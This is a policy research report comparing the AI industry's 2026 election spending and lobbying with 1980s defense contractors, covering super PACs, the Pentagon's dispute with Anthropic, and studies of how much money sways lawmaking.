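In the early 1980s, a contractor that wanted to support a federal candidate had to use a PAC and accept its contribution caps. Since 2010, companies have also been able to give to super PACs, which have no caps.

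Companies that sell to the government are an exception, because federal contractors have been banned from making political contributions since 1940. Public Citizen's *The Case for Requiring Federal Contractors to Disclose Their Secret Political Contributions* explains that the ban was mostly redundant while the law kept all corporations from spending on federal elections, and that *Citizens United* made it relevant again. The ban also applies to far more government business than it did in 1940. In 2020, the government paid contractors $665 billion, about four times the entire 1940 federal budget, adjusted for inflation.

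An AI company with a Pentagon contract generally cannot give its own money to a federal super PAC. Its executives and investors still can, and AI executives and investors supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's money. The ban does not apply to state elections, where Meta has concentrated its spending.

The Campaign Legal Center notes that the AI industry, along with other interests, also gave millions of dollars to President Trump's inaugural committee, which had dropped the customary limits on donations.

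### Election spending in 2026 dollars

The best figures for the early 1980s come from an Associated Press review of the 20 largest defense contractors, published in the Oregon Daily Emerald as *Defense firms give millions for politics* (1985). The contractors' PACs gave $3.6 million in the 1984 elections, twice as much as in 1980. Consumer prices are now about 3.2 times as high as in 1984 and four times as high as in 1980.

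| Spending | Original amount | In 2026 dollars | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACs of the 20 largest contractors, 1980 elections | About $1.8 million | About $7 million | Smaller contractors, executives' personal gifts, advertising |
| PACs of the 20 largest contractors, 1984 elections | $3.6 million | About $11.5 million | Smaller contractors, executives' personal gifts, advertising |
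| PACs of 19 SDI contractors, three years to March 1986 | $6 million | About $19 million | Contractors without SDI work, executives' personal gifts |
| AI super PACs on the industry side, 2026 elections | $39.6 million | $39.6 million | State committees, nonprofits, direct gifts to candidates |
| All AI super PACs, 2026 elections | $79 million | $79 million | State committees, nonprofits, direct gifts to candidates |

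The SDI figure, from the Los Angeles Times, overlaps with the one for 1984, so the two should not be added together.

AI super PACs on the industry side spent more than three times as much as the 20 defense contractors' PACs gave in 1984, and all AI super PACs together spent about seven times as much. Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million gift to Leading the Future was more than double the contractors' combined total.

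The gap is even wider relative to the size of each industry. The 20 contractors held $69 billion in government contracts in 1984, so their PACs gave about 5 cents for every $1,000 of those contracts. The Campaign Legal Center puts American AI revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, over $100 billion in 2026. AI super PACs therefore spent roughly 80 cents to $1.90 per $1,000 of revenue.

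These comparisons probably exaggerate the difference in influence. A PAC gives money directly to a candidate, who can use it for anything the campaign needs and pays lower advertising rates than a super PAC. Contractors also chose their recipients carefully. Senator John Warner, a senior member of the Armed Services Committee, received the most, $80,050, or about $256,000 today. Of the 20 House members who received more than $15,000 from these PACs, 17 voted in March 1985 to build more MX missiles. The top House recipient, Joseph Addabbo, opposed the MX but chaired the subcommittee that controlled defense spending, so contractors apparently wanted access to him even without his vote.

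Super PACs can attack an opponent on a much larger scale. Leading the Future spent more than 30 times as much against Alex Bores as the 20 contractors gave Warner, after adjusting for inflation.

### Lobbying then and now

There is no reliable total for what contractors spent on lobbying in the early 1980s. Under the disclosure law of the time, companies filed reports with two congressional officials who had no power to investigate them, and the government rarely enforced the penalties, according to Rock.

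Contractors also tried to charge taxpayers for some of their lobbying. In 1977, government auditors found that Rockwell had claimed $17,185 for 100 copies of a film promoting the B-1, and that Martin Marietta had claimed $181,000 for building rapport with members of Congress. In October 1981, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger prohibited charges for lobbying, but nobody had settled what counted as lobbying.

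The defense industry still seems to spend more on federal lobbying than the leading AI companies. It spent over $139 million in 2023 and employed 904 lobbyists, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Political Footprint of the Military Industry* (2024). Meta, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $55 million in 2025.

The five-company total leaves out Amazon, Nvidia, AI investors and trade groups, and it includes a lot of lobbying unrelated to AI. A broader estimate of almost $130 million for AI lobbying in 2025 covers what clients in every industry paid outside firms, but not what companies spent on their own lobbyists. Some of those clients may be defense contractors. The defense total is also two years older, and AI companies' spending is growing fast. In 2025, OpenAI's rose by nearly 70% and Anthropic's by more than 330%, according to Bloomberg Government's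 *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

Contractors still rely more on lobbying and direct gifts than on super PACs. Defense companies' PACs and individual donors gave members of Congress nearly $5 million in the first months of 2026, according to Military Times' *Defense contractors have donated millions to members of Congress, new report finds* (2026). Much of that money went to members with influence over military purchasing, as it did in 1984. The total excludes money for candidates who were not yet in Congress.

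### AI companies as military suppliers

The two industries increasingly overlap. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were joining Google's Gemini on its internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The department is also starting to use versions of frontier models tuned for military work. Palantir builds AI systems for defense agencies, and newer weapons companies such as Anduril now donate to members of Congress, as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman do.

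Contractors have their own reasons to lobby on AI. Joel Richard, who leads the technology practice at the lobbying firm Invariant, told Bloomberg Government that every sector was trying to position itself in Washington, either to gain a market advantage or "to secure government contracts".

Military sales could give AI companies an ally inside the government, much as the B-1 bomber gave Rockwell one in the Air Force. An officer who depends on a model may object to a safety law that could delay the next version. But these sales also give the government a way to put pressure on the companies.

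### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws its timeline from a court opinion.

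On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. That period ended in early September, but on September 11 the Pentagon was still moving classified work to other models and expected to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Claude may have been hard to replace, or the lawsuits may have slowed the transition.

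Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under more than one law, and the results so far conflict:

- **California.** On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The Pentagon may stop buying Claude, but it may not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or bar military contractors from unrelated business with it, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains.
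- **Washington, D.C.** On September 25, a federal appeals court ruled 2 to 1 that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a national security risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors".

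The request still appeared to be pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's other business unless a higher court overturns it.

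The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It could have acted on that argument by buying from someone else. The measures that Lin blocked went much further, because they threatened Anthropic's sales to customers who had no part in the dispute.

Anthropic could refuse because most of its business did not depend on the Pentagon. A traditional contractor has far less freedom to do so. The appeals court's decision may also make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Anthropic continued its political spending despite the pressure, announcing its second $20 million gift to Public First Action in July, four months after Hegseth's declaration.

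### Whether advocates face a harder opponent now

Safety advocates face more private political spending than the peace groups did, with fewer legal limits on it. They also need a new law to stop companies from doing something the companies can already do. But the peace groups' main opponent was the government, and contractors' donations are a poor measure of the government's strength.

In fiscal year 1982, the Defense Department spent over $2 million on entertaining members of Congress, their staff and their spouses, according to documents that Rock cites. That was more than half of what the 20 largest contractors' PACs gave in the 1984 elections. Federal law restricted the department's lobbying, but officials could call their work "legislative liaison" if a member of Congress had asked for the contact. Much of the debate depended on secret information about Soviet forces, which the government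 controlled. AI companies can keep their own test results confidential, but they cannot classify a rival's evidence or send the CIA and the State Department to argue their case, as the Reagan administration did against the nuclear freeze.

The federal government is taking sides now too. The Trump administration has pushed for preemption and pressured Republican legislators in Utah to drop a safety bill. But it has also tried to punish one of the country's leading AI companies, and it has not had enough control over Congress or the states to override state laws. Safety advocates can win binding laws in the states, which the nuclear freeze campaign could not. Voters in nine states endorsed a freeze in 1982, but none of those states had the power to impose one. California and New York have enacted binding rules for frontier developers and can enforce them unless Congress preempts them.

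## How far the resource gap limits safety advocates

Safety advocates have won binding laws in California and New York even though the industry spends far more on lobbying. Research on American politics suggests that the side with more money often loses. But money also helps in ways that are hard to see in a count of wins and losses. For an AI safety law, the resource gap probably matters most when the details are written and when an agency carries the law out, and least in a vote that gets national attention.

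### The richer side wins about half the time

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 federal issues for about four years each. To find typical issues rather than famous ones, they drew organizations at random from lobbying reports, with busier organizations more likely to come up, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue he or she had worked on. The answers ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and later checked who had gotten what they wanted.

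In an analysis that treated everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side, the side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47% of the time. Neither rate is distinguishable from chance.

In one campaign in the study, telephone companies wanted Congress to repeal a 3% tax on phone service. They had almost every advantage, including money, nearly 100 allied groups, no organized opponents and a government budget surplus. The repeal still failed, because the economy weakened and Congress lost interest in tax cuts outside the president's plan.

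Baumgartner and colleagues give several reasons why money and success are so weakly related. A rich group that pushes for change tends to provoke opposition from other rich groups, and large imbalances between sides appeared on only 19 of the 98 issues. Sides also tend to include both rich and poor members, who win or lose together. The AI safety side, for example, includes both Anthropic and a watchdog group with one employee.

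Existing policy is also hard to change. After four years, it was the same on 58 of the 98 issues. It may already favor whoever won earlier fights, so a wealthy industry can do well without winning anything new.

Money helped when one side had much more of it, especially if that side was defending existing policy. With a large advantage in resources, defenders won six times out of seven and challengers won five times out of 12. The study also estimated how each side's chances varied with its resources and the presidential administration's position.

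| Side | What changes | Estimated chance of success after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Defends existing policy | Goes from relatively poor to relatively rich | Rises from 76% to 94% |
| Seeks change | Goes from relatively poor to relatively rich | Rises from 17% to 32% |
| Defends existing policy | The administration pushes for change | Falls from 88% to 29% |
| Seeks change | The administration defends existing policy | Falls from 24% to 6% |

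"Relatively poor" and "relatively rich" here mean the 20th and 80th percentiles of resources compared with opponents. The estimates are rough because they come from fewer than 200 sides. Money mattered less than the administration's position, and the effect of money was weaker or absent after four years.

These results suggest that safety advocates are in the worst position when they ask Congress for a new law, because they have less money than their opponents and are trying to change the status quo. They are in a better position when they defend state laws against preemption. Congress still hasn't passed preemption, even though the Trump administration's support should have made it likely to pass.

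The interviews took place before *Citizens United*, when nobody could give $25 million to a super PAC. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the same 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained ground on citizen groups.

### How lobbying changed the odds of a climate bill

Spending could help companies even if it is only weakly linked to success, because they may spend the most when they expect to lose. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, tried to get around this problem by studying the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill passed the House in 2009 but never reached a vote in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey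 Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

Meng and Rode estimated how much the climate bill would have raised or lowered the value of each publicly traded company. They compared these estimates with lobbying records and modeled how each side's spending changed the bill's chances. Lobbying by companies that expected to lose was more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain. Lobbying overall cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

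They estimated the expected cost to society at $60 billion, which implies that the law would have been worth about $460 billion. A modest change in a law's chance of passing can therefore matter a great deal when the stakes are high.

The estimate depends on their model and concerns a single bill, which had other problems. In emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng lists the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which left Democrats without the 60 votes they needed to overcome a filibuster; President Obama's decision to put health care first; and the rise of the conservative Tea Party movement.

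The 13 points are close to the result from Baumgartner and colleagues, who estimated that going from relatively poor to relatively rich raised a side's chances by 15 to 18 points. Both studies suggest that money changes some outcomes but not most.

The climate study also found that each additional dollar of lobbying had less effect than the one before, so a safety group's second lobbyist may accomplish more than an additional lobbyist at Meta. Meng and Rode found, too, that giving free permits to the right companies would have improved the bill's chances by softening their opposition. Free permits need not weaken a limit on total emissions, whereas California gave up most of its proposed liability rules to soften opposition when it moved from SB 1047 to SB 53.

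### What contributions buy

The economist Gordon Tullock asked in the 1970s why companies spend so little on politics if the government can make or cost them billions. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) argues that contributions mostly do not buy policy. Individuals give most of the money, and they give more as their incomes rise, as they would on a hobby. Only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes, and Ansolabehere and colleagues found little relationship between money and votes after accounting for differences between legislators and between their constituents.

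Tullock's puzzle applies to AI too. If election spending reliably bought policy, $40 million for super PACs would be a bargain for an industry this valuable, and we would expect companies to spend far more. But most of the earlier research concerns contributions with legal caps, so it provides little evidence about whether a super PAC with $80 million can frighten a legislator.

Voting is also only part of a legislator's work. A lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about an ally in Congress who voted the right way but "did not twist arms" to win over other members, because he wanted to raise money from high-tech companies. A study that looked only at votes would count him as a loyal supporter uninfluenced by money.

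Contributions seem to help people get meetings. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, reports a 2013 experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group emailed 191 House offices, all of the same party, to request meetings for its local members, who had all given money to political campaigns. It described them as donors in a random third of the emails and as constituents in the rest.

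| Who met with the group | Described as donors (64 offices) | Described as constituents (127 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone from the office | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more important people. The numbers are small, at eight of 64 offices (12.5%) and three of 127 (2.4%), but a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. The emails did not claim that the donors had given to the member they wanted to meet, so the experiment probably understates the access that a large donor to that member could expect.

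Better access may not lead to better results. The same share of offices in both groups cosponsored the bill, but only nine offices did so, too few to draw a conclusion from. In *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (American Journal of Political Science, 2015), Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that they don't know whether access "translates into tangible influence". Legislators may have given donors more access because they hoped for contributions or because they assumed that donors know more about policy. Safety advocates can also benefit from this access, because many of their supporters are donors.

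### Lobbying as help for allies

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as free labor for allies rather than an attempt to change votes. Legislators care about more issues than they have time for, so a lobbyist who supplies research, counts votes or drafts an amendment lets an ally do more on the issue they share.

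Suppose a state senator has one aide, who spends 30 hours a week on housing and ten on AI. A safety group lends the senator an expert for 20 hours a week. If the senator cares about AI, work on the AI bill could triple to 30 hours. A senator who opposes the bill would have no use for the expert. Like a matching grant, the help gives the senator a reason to keep the aide on the AI bill instead of moving all 40 hours to housing, because the expert's analysis is of little use until the aide turns it into legislation.

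In this model, money can matter without changing anyone's opinion, because the richer side's allies get more done while the poorer side's allies run out of time. Ellis and Groll, in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, add that policymakers can act strategically to get this help. A legislator might put off studying frontier models, hoping that a company or an advocacy group will do the work.

Few legislative aides can judge a technical claim about model training, so outside help is valuable to them. AI companies employ most of the people who have built frontier models, and they control the results of their own tests. In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned the industry's power to set the agenda, and nine mentioned its control of information.

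Access and help may also be most useful to a few established groups. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compares Baumgartner and colleagues' results with work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups do help predict policy. Both can be right if the two sides' total spending cancels out but a few entrenched groups still have influence. However, Baumgartner and colleagues found that having more groups from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful did not improve a side's chances. Some of those groups opposed each other on 17 of the issues.

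### Advertising and elections

Election spending often fails to persuade voters. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choices in general elections was zero.

They found two exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people long before an election, but the effect wore off. They could also persuade when a candidate held unusually unpopular views and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Support for data centers might have been one such view in 2026, but then the exception would have helped the industry's opponents.

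Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw are less pessimistic about advertising in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*. They studied elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing places on either side of a television market's border. Advertising affected results at every level, but much more in races for lower offices than in presidential races.

The difference between the two studies can be explained by how much voters already know. Most voters in a general election know which party they prefer, so an ad adds little. They know much less about candidates for state treasurer, and in a primary they cannot choose by party. The 2026 results fit this explanation. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general election races, according to White, while crypto and AI money both seemed more useful in primaries.

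### From drafting to the floor vote

The research suggests that money buys expertise, access and time with allies, helps to block change, and persuades few voters in prominent races. Money should matter more when few people are watching, though the evidence for that is partly indirect. Baumgartner and colleagues cite political scientist Mark Smith's study of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which struggled to win on issues that united all of business because those issues also mobilized unions, consumers and environmentalists. A narrow amendment rarely mobilizes such broad opposition. But in the Baumgartner team's own data, policy was about as likely to change on little-known issues as on famous ones.

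A nonprofit can afford to draft a bill, since a few lawyers can write a good model bill. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety helped sponsor SB 1047. The resource gap matters more once companies comment on the draft, which is when Alex Bores dropped outside audits from the RAISE Act. Advocates may have had good arguments for audits, but the companies would have had to carry them out and could describe the practical problems in more detail.

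A large company can also hire lobbyists in many state capitals to read each year's AI bills, while a safety group has to choose a few states and may miss an exemption in a bill elsewhere.

In committee, members and staff revise a bill's text, and few reporters follow each change. Hall and Deardorff's model predicts that lobbyists can help the most at this stage. Baumgartner and colleagues found that support from committee leaders and similar mid-level officials was one of the few resources clearly linked to success. Legislators removed an outside audit requirement from SB 53 shortly before the final vote. The public record does not show whether company lobbying caused that change, but lobbying can plausibly achieve changes of this kind.

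A bill can also fail because nobody schedules a vote on it. More than 40% of the sides in Baumgartner and colleagues' study had trouble getting attention or support. In Congress, inattention may hurt safety advocates more than organized opposition does. The AI bills that House committees approved in 2026 were still waiting for floor votes in September. More money could pay for the staff and meetings needed to keep leaders' attention on a bill, but it cannot add floor time.

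The resource gap should matter least in a floor vote on a well-known bill, because legislators have to take a public position and other groups may join the fight. SB 1047, the RAISE Act and Illinois's safety bill all passed by wide margins despite industry opposition. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws is the clearest example, although many of the senators were protecting laws on children or artists.

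### Signature, rules and enforcement

At the signature stage, a single official decides, often after private conversations, so access is more useful than advertising. AI companies matter so much to California's economy that they did not need to spend much on lobbying for Governor Newsom to take their objections to SB 1047 seriously. Matching the industry's budget would not have given safety advocates an equivalent argument.

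The estimates in *Lobbying and Policy Change* also suggest that a president's position can outweigh money. Drug companies had more resources than the groups that wanted to let African countries use generic AIDS drugs without the companies' permission. Congress dropped the idea, but President Clinton adopted it by executive order.

The gap is likely to be widest in rule-making, when an agency decides what a law requires in practice. A rule from New York's new AI office defining a reportable incident under the RAISE Act could matter as much as any clause in the act, but it would attract far less attention than a vote. Companies can assign lawyers and engineers to write detailed comments on a proposed rule, while a safety group may have one person covering several states.

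Lobbyists can also influence an agency through the legislature. Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists help sympathetic legislators challenge agency decisions, which most legislators would otherwise have little time or reason to do. These challenges draw attention to an issue and can make officials worry about an investigation.

The best research is weakest on agency rule-making. Baumgartner and colleagues warn that they probably undercounted issues handled entirely by agencies, because the lawyers and engineers who work on regulations often do not register as lobbyists. Their findings that money matters little may therefore not apply to rule-making.

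Congress can revoke a rule even after an agency has finished it. Unions spent years pressing for rules to prevent injuries from repetitive or strenuous work, and the Clinton administration issued them after the November 2000 election. Business groups objected furiously, and Congress revoked the rules within months, before they had taken effect. The Bush administration never wrote the replacement it had promised.

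Enforcement depends on someone noticing a violation. If a company breaks the safety plan it published under SB 53, much of the evidence is inside the company. Outside groups can compare published plans with what companies do, which takes time and technical skill. More money for watchdogs would help, but it would not have forced xAI to improve its cursory plan, because the main limit in that case was the law itself. Whistleblower protection may help enforcement more than a larger advocacy budget would, because employees already have the information.

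Additional money would therefore probably help safety advocates most during rule-making, followed by the revision of bills in committee. Advocates have directed much of their new money to elections, where the evidence for its value is mixed. Supporting a legislator in a close primary may still be worthwhile, since an ally must be in office to write a bill, but campaign contributions do not replace technical experts who can answer an agency's questions.

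### What voters think about AI

Rogelberg reports that 57% of American voters in a March 2026 NBC News poll thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of U.S. adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. Questions like Gallup's measure general sympathy for regulation rather than support for a particular law, and a company could truthfully say that it also favors some rules.

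Fewer voters prioritize AI than most other issues, as its low rank in the Blue Rose survey in the first half of 2026 suggests. A legislator who weakens a safety bill therefore risks little at the next election, which makes it easier for lobbyists to influence legislators.

The Blue Rose ranking came before several of the year's major AI controversies, including Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. The resignation got the attention of some members of Congress, but that does not show that catastrophic risk had become a priority for voters.

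There is better evidence that voters grew angrier about data centers. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

In November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local ballot measures to restrict data center construction, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of the data centers objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

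These votes are strong evidence that companies with far more money can lose when the public cares and decides directly. Lobbyists cannot privately negotiate an amendment with all of a town's voters. But the voters were choosing what to allow near their homes, and someone who votes against a data center because of its water use may have no opinion about whether AI companies should publish safety plans.

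Safety advocates could try to bypass the legislature by putting their own rules on a state ballot. That would take away some of the industry's advantages, but collecting signatures and advertising across a large state are expensive. Ballot measures also carry no party label, so advertising might persuade more people than it does in a race for Congress. The data center campaigns had local residents with an immediate complaint, but a law on catastrophic risk would need another way to hold voters' attention.

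### Bills that nobody introduces

All of this research could underestimate the power of money because it mostly studies fights that took place. Suppose ten legislators each consider introducing a bill to make AI companies liable for catastrophes. Eight give up because they fear a super PAC, two introduce their bills, and one bill passes. Safety advocates would appear to have won half the time, even though fear of the super PAC had stopped eight of the ten bills.

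Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their sample left out issues with no chance, because no lobbyist was working on them. The Cato Institute's review of the book adds that money secured a place in the debate without guaranteeing victory, and that the concerns of poor people were missing from the agenda.

AI super PACs could have this effect even when they lose races, as long as other politicians fear them. White thinks crypto super PACs got much of their leverage from legislators' fear, which the PACs' losses in 2026 should have reduced.

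Some features of recent laws are consistent with deterrence. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act has a general duty to prevent catastrophic harm or a ban on releasing unsafe models, although earlier bills had one or the other. But these omissions do not establish deterrence, because legislators had also learned which provisions governors would reject, and some may have decided that disclosure was the better policy.

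Researchers could test the objection in several ways:

- **Drafting requests.** Legislators often ask nonpartisan staff to write a bill before they introduce it. Where those records are available, researchers could count the frontier safety bills that legislators requested and then abandoned, and interview the legislators about why.
- **Comparisons between states.** Leading the Future began in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. If fear of it matters, first-time sponsorship of frontier safety bills should fall more in those states than in similar ones. Bills on deepfakes, which the network has less reason to fight, should not show the same drop. New York and California already have safety laws, so researchers would have to allow for legislators there seeing less need for another one.
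- **An experiment.** A safety group could offer the same model bill to many state legislators and tell a random half of them about sponsors of AI safety bills who later won elections, such as Scott Wiener in California and Doug Fiefia in Utah. If more of the legislators in that half agreed to sponsor the bill, fear of losing an election had probably been holding some of them back.

The experiment could miss legislators who fear losing donations rather than elections. It would also measure only what legislators do now, after SB 1047 and the campaign against Bores have shaped their expectations. The drafting records could go back to before Leading the Future launched and show whether legislators began abandoning more bills afterward.
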